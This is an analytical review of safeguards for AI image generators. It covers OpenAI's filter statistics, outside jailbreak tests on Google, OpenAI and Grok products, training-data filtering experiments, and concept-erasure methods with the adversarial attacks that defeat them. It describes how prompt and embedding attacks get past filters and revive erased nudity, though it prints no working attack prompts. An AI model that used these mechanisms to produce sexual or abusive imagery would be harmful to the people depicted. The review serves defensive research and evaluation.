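DALL·E 3's filters dealt mainly with text requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that is part of the chatbot's model and can also alter photographs that users upload. An upload can supply what a developer removed from the training data, such as a particular person's face, so OpenAI now has to check uploads too.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, a language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. A reasoning model that interprets both text and images then checks the prompt together with any uploads, partly to catch malicious edits, and checks the finished picture before the user receives it. OpenAI no longer includes blocklists or prompt rewriting among the layers it describes.

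OpenAI also checks uploads against hashes of known CSAM and uses Thorn's classifier to look for new material. Outsiders know little about how accurate such classifiers are. According to Tech Policy Press, fewer than five are commercially available, and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for the company's own CSAM classifier.

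OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) provides the best public evidence of how much the filters contribute, because OpenAI counted the violating pictures before and after filtering. It used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated judge rated each picture ten times. In "thinking" mode, a reasoning model works on the request before the system draws anything.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
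|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In standard mode, filtering reduced the rate of violating pictures from 22.0% to 0.9%. The two checks complemented each other well because they mostly missed different pictures. The prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violating pictures that the image check missed, or 69%, which is not much worse than its overall rate of 77%.

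Thinking mode provides better evidence for training the model itself to be safe. OpenAI attributes thinking mode's lower rate of violating pictures to training that taught the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. But the filters caught a smaller share of the remaining violations, probably because these were harder to recognise. If the filters had still caught 96.1%, only about 0.3% of all the pictures would have got through, instead of 0.8%. So a developer cannot estimate the benefit of combining two safeguards by multiplying their separate success rates.

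OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and the faster Flare. With sexual prompts, Sunburst produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 89.1% of the attempts. With hateful prompts, it produced a safe picture 87.7% of the time, and the filters blocked 11.9%. Some of the blocked requests might have led to safe pictures anyway, but OpenAI still seems to depend on its filters much more for sexual content than for hate.

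Overall, 1.09% of attempts on Sunburst ended with an unsafe picture that the filters would have let through, compared with 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of the differences from Images 2.0 was statistically significant. Some category results rest on very few pictures. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would make Sunburst's 0.52% a single picture.

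These rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't apply to ordinary use. But even a very small failure rate matters for a large service. Users make about 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). If one in a million were unsafe and got past the filters, that would be 4,000 a week.

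### Why outside tests cannot tell the layers apart

Companies rarely publish separate figures like those for Images 2.0, and their terminology can make it hard to tell which safeguards they use. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that the model's "post-training mitigations" may include "production filtering" and watermarking, neither of which involves training. The phrase "post-training mitigations" in a model card therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer used fine-tuning or RLHF for safety.

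Testers outside the company have a similar problem. In October 2026, the security company White Circle published results for newly released image products from Google and OpenAI. Its researchers, who could only use the products as a customer would, tried to get nude pictures past the safeguards. EURweb reports that they succeeded in 20.7% of attempts against Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and 9.5% against its predecessor, Nano Banana 2. The rates for OpenAI's products were 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules, so the rate per picture was lower.

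It is natural to read this as evidence that the newer models are less safe, but the test measured whole products. For a forbidden picture to reach the user, the prompt has to pass the first check, the model has to draw the picture, and the output check has to miss it. If $a$, $b$ and $m$ are the probabilities of these three events, each given that the previous ones have happened, the success rate for a single picture is

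$$P=a\times b\times m$$

Suppose the prompt check lets through half of the attempts, the model then draws a forbidden picture 40% of the time, and the output check misses 10% of those. The success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%. That rate doubles to 4% if a new version of the model draws the forbidden picture 80% of the time, or if the model stays the same and the output check starts to miss 20%. The company can tell these two cases apart by counting what the model draws with the filters switched off, but a customer cannot.

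White Circle has suggested two explanations for its results, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put more effort into new abilities than into security. White Circle has not established either explanation, and a change in the filters would explain the results just as well.

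OpenAI's own figures suggest the opposite. In its test with sexual prompts, unsafe pictures got through 1.04% of the time with Flare and 2.07% with Images 2.0. That may be a difference of only two pictures, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas White Circle's software searched for approaches that worked, so White Circle's result is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do with prompts alone. White Circle may also have tested different filters, since OpenAI noted in 2023 that DALL·E 3 sometimes had different safeguards in ChatGPT and in the version for software developers.

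XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, from January 2026, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 fail in very different ways. Results were safe 52% of the time for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream. Nano Banana Pro tended to turn a harmful request into a milder picture, while Seedream tended either to block the request or, when its filters failed, to produce a highly toxic picture. A serious weakness of relying mainly on filters is that nothing limits the harm once a request gets past them.

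### How quickly an operator can change the rules

Safeguards depend heavily on the operator, as was clear in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on X. Grok let users edit photographs of people, and many used it to digitally undress women and, in some cases, children. The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* reports that xAI admitted to "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. One researcher estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed people.

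By the middle of the month, X had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing and limited image generation to paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. In countries where such pictures are illegal, it also blocked the creation of images of real people in underwear. The limits by country and subscription must work outside the model, because they depend on who is asking. The block on edits probably does too, because it arrived so quickly, though xAI could have retrained the model as well.

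No one could have filtered a dataset and trained a new model in that time, so the episode supports the argument about speed. But X tightened the rules only after weeks of misuse and pressure from several governments, and it could loosen them just as quickly. People whose photographs are online have to trust the company to keep the restrictions in place.

The restrictions also have to work. Malwarebytes describes two rounds of tests in which reporters got sexualised pictures from Grok for 45 of 55 prompts and, a few days later, for 29 of 43. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that researchers could still get forbidden pictures from Grok, although it repeatedly refused when Axios tried.

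### What happens when users have the weights

Supporters of filtering the data and of training for safety reply that outer filters don't protect an open-weight model, because anyone can run it without them. Often there is no filter to remove. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Seven complied with a direct request to undress the person in a photograph, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. The nonprofit also put its own editing tools on the site. These tools recorded requests but produced no pictures. They received more than 1,000 requests in a week, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests were attempts to undress someone, and nearly 7% of those involved children.

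The Internet Watch Foundation wants developers to build safeguards into the image generators themselves. Watson reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025. AI Forensics recommends that Hugging Face filter prompts and pictures across its site. Those filters would help with models people run on Hugging Face's servers, but not with copies they have already downloaded.

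## Can a model still draw what was filtered out?

A downloaded model has no operator to filter its pictures, so it would be much safer if it couldn't draw the forbidden ones. Supporters of data filtering can point to GLIDE, which could not draw people after it was trained without pictures of them. Bogen and colleagues reply that a model can produce things that were never in its training data. Filtering prevents a model from drawing some pictures but not others, and experiments have begun to show which.

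### Drawing something new from learned parts

A model that has seen red cars and green apples may be able to draw a green car. Researchers call this ability to combine learned parts into a picture unlike any in the training data composition, or compositional generalisation. It is a problem for safety because the parts of a harmful picture are often harmless. A model trained on pictures of kitchens, knives, red paint and people lying down has seen most of what it needs to draw a murder scene.

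The clearest evidence comes from very simple pictures. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on 5,000 images of shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. The training data contained only four of the eight possible combinations, but the models learned to draw the others too. They learned combinations that differed from the training images in one respect after about 20 passes through the data, and the small blue triangle, which differed in two, after about 40.

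The researchers explain the delay by multiplication. A model that draws a small blue triangle has to get the size, the colour and the shape right, so its chance of success is roughly the product of three chances. Suppose it has a probability $p$ of learning each ability at any given step, and a picture requires $n$ abilities. The probability that it has learned all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P(n)=\bigl(1-(1-p)^t\bigr)^n$$

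With $p=0.05$, the model has a 64% chance of having learned any one ability after 20 steps, but a 26% chance of having learned all three of a given set. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 87%. The ability to compose can therefore seem to appear suddenly, some time after a model has learned the parts.

This arithmetic suggests that a filter has to remove one part of the combination completely, which should bring the product to almost zero. If a developer deletes only images of the finished combination, the model can still learn every part of it. For this reason, Thorn advises against putting pictures of children and adult sexual content in the same training set.

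Okawa and colleagues also suggest that a filter needn't be perfect. In their experiments, the model learned to change a shape's colour after about ten examples of one combination, but learned to change the shape itself only after the number of examples passed a threshold. If harmful concepts have thresholds too, a developer only has to keep the number of examples below them. But the number needed differed even between colour and shape, so a developer could not easily know the threshold for violence.

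In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested what helps a model combine shapes and colours it hadn't seen together. They varied how many colours each shape appeared in, keeping the training set at about 15,000 images. With two colours per shape, the model drew about 40% of the unseen combinations correctly, and with six or more it drew all of them correctly. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve the results.

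The models were much worse at going beyond the range of their training. A model trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels, but failed at 27. The models also struggled with some new combinations. After training on three-quarters of the possible pairings of shape and number, they drew the right shape in only 10% of the pairings they hadn't seen.

Web datasets show people and everyday objects in a huge variety of combinations. If these results carry over to photographs, a model trained on such data should be good at combining harmless things in harmful ways but bad at drawing something it has never seen in any form. Whether they carry over is highly uncertain, because coloured shapes are very different from photographs of people.

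### Seven datasets, one model

Friedrich and colleagues ran the most direct test of filtering on a full text-to-image model. They started with 7.94 million captioned images generated by other AI models, mainly Flux and Midjourney. LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) unsafe. The team made six more datasets by deleting unsafe images, duplicating them or taking smaller samples. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter flow model on each of the seven datasets, with the same settings and number of training steps.

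Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts split evenly across LlavaGuard's nine harm categories. Many of the prompts came from websites such as Civitai, where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, so the test is fairly realistic about what people ask for. LlavaGuard provided the main ratings, and three other judges rated the same images as a check.

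| Training images | Contamination rate | Different unsafe images | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 96,000, plus duplicates | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 96,000, plus duplicates | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

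The first four rows show that filtering works. They also show that the effect levels off, since nearly doubling the contamination rate from 5% to 9.6% added less than one percentage point. The team summarised the results with a curve, where $p$ is the contamination rate in per cent:

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\times\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

The curve starts at 16.6%, never rises above 27.2%, and completes half of that rise by the time contamination reaches 1.2%. Because it has four adjustable parameters and was fitted to only seven data points, it is a convenient summary rather than a law. Its steep start means that removing the last unsafe images has the largest effect per image. Cutting contamination by seven-eighths, from 9.6% to 1.2%, lowered the unsafe rate by 5.8 points, and removing the remaining eighth lowered it by another 4.

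Random variation cannot explain the difference. The team trained five models on the clean dataset and five on the unfiltered one, changing only the random seed. The clean models had average unsafe rates between 14.5% and 19.3%, and the unfiltered ones between 21.6% and 22.0%. These averages may be slightly wrong, because in the published results for both datasets, the first row and the first column are identical, which looks like a copying error.

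### Proportion and count

At the same contamination rate, a large dataset contains more unsafe images than a small one, so it is useful to know whether their number matters or only their share.

Two comparisons in the table help to separate the effect of the number of unsafe images from that of their share of the dataset. At a contamination rate of 1.2%, the training set of 7.94 million images contained eight times as many different unsafe images as the set of 1 million, yet the resulting models' unsafe rates were statistically indistinguishable (20.6% and 21.5%). Putting all 96,000 unsafe images from the large unfiltered dataset into the smaller one, where they made up a much larger share of the total, raised the rate to 26.2%.

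The results might reflect how often each model saw unsafe images rather than their proportion in the dataset. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. About 310,000 of those were unsafe at 1.2% contamination and about 2.5 million at 9.6%, whatever the size of the dataset.

To check this, the team trained a model at 0.6% contamination for twice as long. It saw unsafe images twice as often, but its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the contamination rate without extra training added 1.6 percentage points. This was a single run, but it suggests that the proportion of unsafe images matters more than their number. If so, a filter that removes a given share of the unsafe images should work about as well on 8 million images as on 1 million. No one has tested whether this also holds for billions.

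The number of training images may matter more when the harm involves one particular subject. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a person's face or an artist's style. They counted how often hundreds of celebrities, politicians and artists appeared in the training data, and had three versions of the model generate 1,000 images for each. The resemblance increased sharply once a person or style had between 200 and 600 training images. In a dataset of 2.3 billion images, 600 is less than 0.00003%.

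The two findings are compatible because Friedrich and colleagues measured how often a model produces unsafe images across thousands of varied prompts, while Verma and colleagues measured when a model can recognisably draw one specific thing. The second measure is more relevant to NCII, where the harm depends on a real person's face. Verma and colleagues' estimate is approximate because they compared different people within the same models instead of retraining a model with more images of one person. Still, if a dataset held a million images of some subject, a filter that removed 99.9% of them would leave 1,000, which could be enough for a model to learn to draw that subject.

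Despite its title, Friedrich and colleagues' *No Safe Dose* doesn't rule out the kind of threshold that Okawa and colleagues propose. The lowest nonzero contamination rate in its experiments was 0.6%, or about 48,000 unsafe images, and much smaller amounts might have no measurable effect.

### Why clean data still leaves unsafe images

Even with no flagged images in its training data, the model produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. This result is the strongest evidence for using filters outside the model, so its cause matters.

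LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe training images, so the team built a stricter dataset of images that all four judges considered safe. This discarded another 14.7%, but the unsafe rate fell by only 3 points, to 13.6%. Missed images probably account for that fall, since at least two of the three other judges had flagged about 1% of the supposedly clean images, and a contamination rate of 1.2% had added 4 points in the main experiment. But missed images can hardly account for the remaining 13.6%.

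Another possible explanation was that AI-generated training images might carry over traces of what the older models had learned. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training a model on 1.5 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard had labelled safe. The unsafe rate was higher, at 23.1%, so the problem isn't limited to synthetic data. The reason for the increase is unclear, because real photographs may offer a greater variety of parts to combine, but the photographic dataset was also smaller and had different captions. The team didn't train a model on unfiltered photographs for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much filtering would help with the kind of data most developers use.

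That leaves the text encoder and the image generator. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the encoder, which was trained on separate, unfiltered web data. Their main evidence came from replacing it with CLIP or with Safe-CLIP, which treats unsafe captions like safe ones.

| Text encoder | Unsafe rate, clean data | Unsafe rate, 1.2% contamination |
|---|---|---|
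| T5-Gemma (used in the main experiment) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The fairest comparison is between CLIP and Safe-CLIP, because they have the same architecture. Safe-CLIP cut the unsafe rate on clean data by about a third. Filtering lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points with every encoder, so a developer can benefit from using both.

In the revised paper, Friedrich and colleagues no longer treat the encoder as the main cause. They calculated the average difference between T5-Gemma's embeddings of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, then removed this "unsafe direction" from the encoder's output during image generation. If the encoder had been adding unsafe content in this way, the rate of unsafe images should have fallen, but it rose from 15.6% to 16.8%. They now think the generator combines individually safe parts into unsafe images.

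This is probably right, but it is an argument by elimination. The test removed only one direction from the encoder's output, and an encoder could represent unsafe content in more complicated ways. The two explanations are also compatible, because a generator can only assemble the scene specified by the encoder's output, and Safe-CLIP's output specifies a milder scene. To get direct evidence of composition, researchers would have to remove a harmless ingredient, such as knives, from the training data and see whether the model drew fewer violent scenes. Friedrich and colleagues did not try this.

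Their controls also don't rule out mistakes by the judge. Among the models measured after 25,000 training steps, LlavaGuard flagged 29% to 34% of the images, with hardly any difference between the clean model and the unfiltered one. By the end of training, the clean model's rate had fallen to 16.6%. More training on clean data should not make a model worse at composing scenes, so many of the early images were probably malformed rather than unsafe. Some of the images flagged at the end may be errors of the same kind. The four judges gave widely different rates, but none was close to zero.

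Most of the prompts that produced unsafe images did so only some of the time. The team ran 256 prompts 16 times each on a clean model. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and the rest sometimes did. A determined user who can generate many images therefore has much better odds of getting an unsafe one than the rate for a single image suggests.

### Can ordinary users get unsafe images by accident?

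Contamination raised the unsafe rate only on adversarial prompts, from 18.3% with clean data to 29.2% at 9.6% contamination. On safe prompts, all seven models had rates between 0.5% and 1.5%, with no upward trend, and the most contaminated model had the lowest rate. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that ordinary users would not notice whether a developer had filtered the data.

That seems to conflict with OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* from 2022, which warned that an unfiltered model might return explicit images for seemingly innocent prompts. OpenAI gave no figures, so the controlled experiment is better evidence, but the experiment cannot detect small risks. If contamination raised the rate of unsafe images on safe prompts from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test of 1,000 prompts would produce about one more unsafe image, while a service that makes billions of images a week would produce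 millions more.

Captions may also explain the difference. A model is most likely to generate nudity by accident when its training captions don't mention the nudity in the images, as with the ImageNet picture labelled "bath tub". The captions in this experiment came largely from AI models, which usually describe an image more fully than the text beside it on a website. A model trained on such captions should be less likely to associate harmless words with unsafe images. OpenAI's warning may therefore still hold for models trained on raw web captions.

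### Which harms respond to filtering

Filtering works better for some harms than for others. The table shows six of the nine categories. The last three columns give the share of all 10,000 generated images that LlavaGuard placed in each category.

| Harm | Share of unsafe training images | Clean data | 1.2% contamination | 9.6% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
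| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Nudity and sexual content followed the contamination rate most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the seven models (1 would be a perfect match). Hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs nudity in its training data to learn to depict it, whereas a picture is hateful or humiliating because of its context.

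To build the most contaminated dataset, they added equal numbers of duplicates for each category. This took self-harm from roughly 200 training images to about 80,000, nearly all of them copies, while nudity increased only about fourfold. Yet LlavaGuard still found self-harm in just 60 of the 10,000 generated images. This result calls for some caution because the numbers for hate and self-harm were very low throughout, even though each category had 1,000 prompts of its own. LlavaGuard may have missed such images or placed them in other categories.

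Weapons and drugs made up the largest group of unsafe training images, but removing them reduced that category's share of the output by only 0.8 percentage points. LlavaGuard's policy allows weapons in lawful and safe settings, so the model could still learn what weapons look like from the clean dataset. To produce an unsafe image, it only had to place a weapon in an unlawful or unsafe setting. This is probably the study's best evidence of composition.

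The results suggest that developers should filter most strictly for nudity and sexual content, as many already do, and rely more on other measures for hate and self-harm.

### Quality scores, fine-tuning and released models

Image quality was nearly the same with and without filtering. The models trained on clean and unfiltered data had FID scores of 28.1 and 27.9, ImageReward scores of −1.23 and −1.19, and almost identical CLIPScores. But this filter removed only 1.2% of the images. Removing all images of a subject, such as children, could reduce quality much more.

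Fine-tuning for quality undid much of the safety benefit. The team trained all seven models further on about 3,100 attractive images that every judge rated safe. The models' unsafe rates rose by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points, and the clean model's rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Its advantage over the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

Friedrich and colleagues think the extra training made the models more capable and their images more realistic. That fits the composition explanation, since the models learned nothing unsafe but may have become better at drawing what the prompt described. Distorted images may also have contributed. The models were trained on each picture about 1,600 times, and repeating this schedule with Safe-CLIP damaged the images so badly that the judge flagged the distortions. But a much shorter run also raised the clean model's rate by 8.7 points, so damage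 is unlikely to be the main cause. In that shorter run, the Safe-CLIP model's rate rose by 9.4 points, but it remained safer than the model with T5-Gemma.

The team found a similar pattern among 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. On the same prompts, the unsafe rate rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release, though its rank correlation with release date was only 0.58. Hate and self-harm content increased fastest, while nudity stayed roughly level. This is what one would expect if newer models follow prompts better and developers filter mainly for nudity. But the models also differ in size, training data and fine-tuning, so the survey cannot show the cause.

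The controlled experiments used one family of models. A version with three times as many parameters gave nearly the same results, with unsafe rates of 16.3% on clean data and 19.7% on unfiltered data, but it was still small compared with current systems. The team did not test RLHF or fine-tuning meant to improve safety. Combining filtering with either might work much better than filtering alone.

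Friedrich, the lead author, works at Black Forest Labs, which also provided computing resources. The survey includes the company's Flux models, and the paper suggests that newer models can look less safe for reasons other than weaker safeguards. It also recommends further training of the image generator as one of the most practical near-term measures. This recommendation suits the company, since Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that such training reduced its models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% before release. But the company also promotes data filtering, and the study's main result is that filtering leaves most of the risk in place. The team has made its models, images and ratings available to researchers, who can check the findings.

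### Removing images of children

Creţu and colleagues asked whether removing images of children from the training data would stop people from using a model to create CSAM. They could not test this directly, so they used a harmless stand-in, images of a child wearing glasses. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets, then compared how many attempts a user who could only write prompts would need to get such an image.

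*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) found that filtering added at most about ten attempts to the number a user needed to get the image. The main reason is that even the best detectors miss about 6% of the images of children. If a dataset contained 10 million such images, about 600,000 would remain, a thousand times Verma and colleagues' highest estimate of how many a model needs to imitate a face.

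Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters offer limited protection when the developer keeps the weights private, and none when anyone can download them. The experiment is strong evidence that removing most images of a common subject does not remove a model's ability to draw it. It is weaker evidence about CSAM, because ordinary datasets contain many images of people wearing glasses. Removing adult sexual content as well would take away much of the other material a model could draw on, but a test with glasses cannot measure how much protection that would add.

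## Do trained-in safeguards resist adversarial prompts?

Filtering the training data makes a model less likely to generate unsafe images, but the model can still generate some, so fine-tuning and preference training have to suppress those. The methods described earlier did this fairly well on I2P, but that is weak evidence that they would resist an adversary, who can keep trying prompts until one works.

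An adversary's chances of success depend heavily on their access to the model. An adversary who can only submit prompts can write new ones or reuse ones that worked on other models. Someone who has the weights can also run software that searches for inputs tailored to that model, or bypass the text encoder and give the image generator embeddings that match no real words. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts for which the attack produces the forbidden image.

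### Why a suppressed concept can come back

Fine-tuning changes how a model responds to the inputs covered in training. It usually leaves most of the network that generates the unwanted concept intact, so other inputs may still activate it.

Suppose each embedding consists of two numbers, which the model adds to get a signal. A signal of 1 makes the generator draw the unwanted concept. The concept's name has the embedding (1, 0), so its signal is 1. A developer edits the model to ignore the first number, which reduces the name's signal to 0. But an input with the embedding (0, 1) still gives a signal of 1, so the generator still draws the concept.

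In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined a model from which UCE, a method that edits models by direct calculation, had erased nudity. The word "nudity" now produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures, but a different embedding made the model draw nudity again. UCE had changed only 2.23% of the generator's weights. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* describes the same weakness inside the network, where erasure deactivates the signals linked to a concept and an attack can reactivate them.

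Researchers have repeatedly defeated early erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, with adversarial inputs. According to *AEGIS* (2026), most methods train on a single example of the concept, such as the word "nudity", which leaves many related inputs uncovered.

### Attacking the model during training

The obvious remedy is to find the inputs that still work and train against them too. This is called adversarial training, and researchers had long used it to make image classifiers harder to fool. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied it to concept erasure. Their method, AdvUnlearn, solves one problem inside another:

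$$\min_\theta\;\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)\qquad\text{where}\qquad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\text{ near }c}\;\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c')$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $c$ for the concept to erase. The inner problem, on the right, keeps the weights fixed and searches for the input $c^*$ that best recovers the concept. The outer problem then adjusts the weights to erase whatever $c^*$ produces, using the ESD loss. Because the weights have changed, $c^*$ may no longer recover the concept, so the next round starts with a new search. The researchers ran 1,000 rounds. Ordinary erasure is the special case in which the search always returns the concept's own name.

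To test the result, they erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked the model with software that had full access to its weights. The software searched differently from AdvUnlearn's inner step, so the model had not been trained against this attack.

| Method | Part of the model trained | Attack success rate | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | none | 100% | 16.7 |
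| ESD | image generator | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | image generator | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | image generator | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |

Adding adversarial training alone to ESD made attacks less successful but noticeably damaged ordinary pictures. Adding a penalty for changing the model's response to 243 harmless prompts repaired most of the damage but lost most of the added protection. The method worked well only when applied to the text encoder instead of the generator, perhaps because every prompt passes through the encoder. The penalty is still necessary when training the encoder. ESD on the encoder without it has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but its FID shows that it also ruined ordinary pictures.

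Hardening reduced the success rate of an unfamiliar attack from 73% to 21%. It was less effective against a broader attack, in which the attacker could supply embeddings directly. That attack's success rate was 39.4% for nudity and between 24% and 48% for a painter's style and several kinds of object. Embeddings can take far more values than real words can, so the inner search can miss many more of them.

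The protection also depends on the rest of the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues moved the hardened encoder into other versions of Stable Diffusion without further training. In version 1.5, which is nearly the same as the original model, the attack success rate fell from 95.7% to 16.2%. In two customised versions it fell less, from 90.1% to 61.3% and from 83.1% to 43.0%.

Searching thoroughly is slow. Each round took 79 seconds, and a shortcut that reduced this to 12 seconds raised the success rate to 28.9%.

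### RECE and STEREO

Gong and colleagues built RECE, a much faster version of the same idea, on top of UCE. After each edit, RECE calculates the input that best recovers the concept, erases that input too, and repeats. The whole process takes about three seconds. In a five-round trial, only the inputs found in the first three rounds still produced nudity, so the researchers settled on three rounds, since further erasure would only have harmed ordinary pictures.

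RECE was tested against three attacks not used in its training. The attack that needed no access to the model succeeded 13.4% of the time against RECE and 33.1% against UCE. The two that used the model's weights succeeded about 65% of the time against RECE and about 80% against UCE. RECE is therefore a real improvement on UCE against an adversary who can only write prompts, but it offers little protection against one who has the weights.

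RECE also shows that a safeguard can be less effective against content that its own search underrepresents. Given the prompt "nudity", Stable Diffusion 1.4 almost always generated images of women, and the inputs that RECE found had the same bias. On I2P, RECE removed 96% of the exposed female body parts that NudeNet detected but only 82% of the male ones.

In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue that both RECE and AdvUnlearn fail against an attacker who can supply embeddings, and that repeatedly updating one model improves its protection but worsens its ordinary quality. STEREO first alternates between erasing the concept and finding inputs that bring it back, as AdvUnlearn does, but only to collect a varied set of those inputs. It then returns to the original model and erases the concept once. This final step uses the same arithmetic as classifier-free guidance to set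 a training target that steers the model away from all the collected inputs and towards a harmless "anchor" concept.

Later comparisons by other teams mostly support STEREO's claim to be more robust. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstood an embedding-based attack that still worked on AdvUnlearn, though with some loss of image quality. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) combines the results of four attacks and finds that they succeeded less often overall against STEREO than against RECE. However, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) finds that STEREO significantly damages related concepts that the model was supposed to keep.

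STEREO's success against embedding attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because its own search during training uses the same kind of attack. *TINA* (2026) reports that STEREO only partly resists a newer kind of attack by an attacker who has the model's weights.

### Ready-made prompts are an easier test

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retested many of the older methods on three published sets of adversarial prompts. The test resembles an attack by someone who has no access to the weights and reuses prompts that other people found. The table gives the prompts' average success rates at producing nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

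| Safeguard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 56.0% |
| UCE | 43.4% |
| ESD | 32.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% |
| TEA | 1.1% |

Attacks on AdvUnlearn almost never succeeded here, but they succeeded 21% to 39% of the time in its developers' own harder tests. The two studies used different prompts and detector settings, but the gap is probably mainly because the ready-made prompts weren't tailored to AdvUnlearn. A low attack success rate on a published prompt set shows that a model resists known attacks, but not how it would do against an adversary who adapts.

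TEA, the team's own method, also retrains the text encoder. The training data consists of 50 explicit prompts, each with five harmless versions of the same scene. A second network tries to tell from the encoder's output whether the prompt was explicit, and the encoder learns to fool it. Training takes about five seconds. Farashah and colleagues justify this approach with a bound, which in simplified notation is

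$$R_{\text{explicit}}\;\le\;R_{\text{harmless}}+D$$

Each $R$ is the probability that a prompt of that type leads to nudity. $D$ is the largest difference any classifier can achieve between the shares of encoded explicit prompts and encoded harmless prompts it flags. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 60% of the explicit prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, explicit prompts can produce nudity at most 11% of the time. This limit holds because the generator receives only the encoder's output, so it cannot respond to differences missing from that output.

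The bound is valid only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as those used to measure $D$. An adversary looks for prompts unlike any the developer tried, so even $D=0$ on the training prompts would guarantee nothing about the adversary's prompts.

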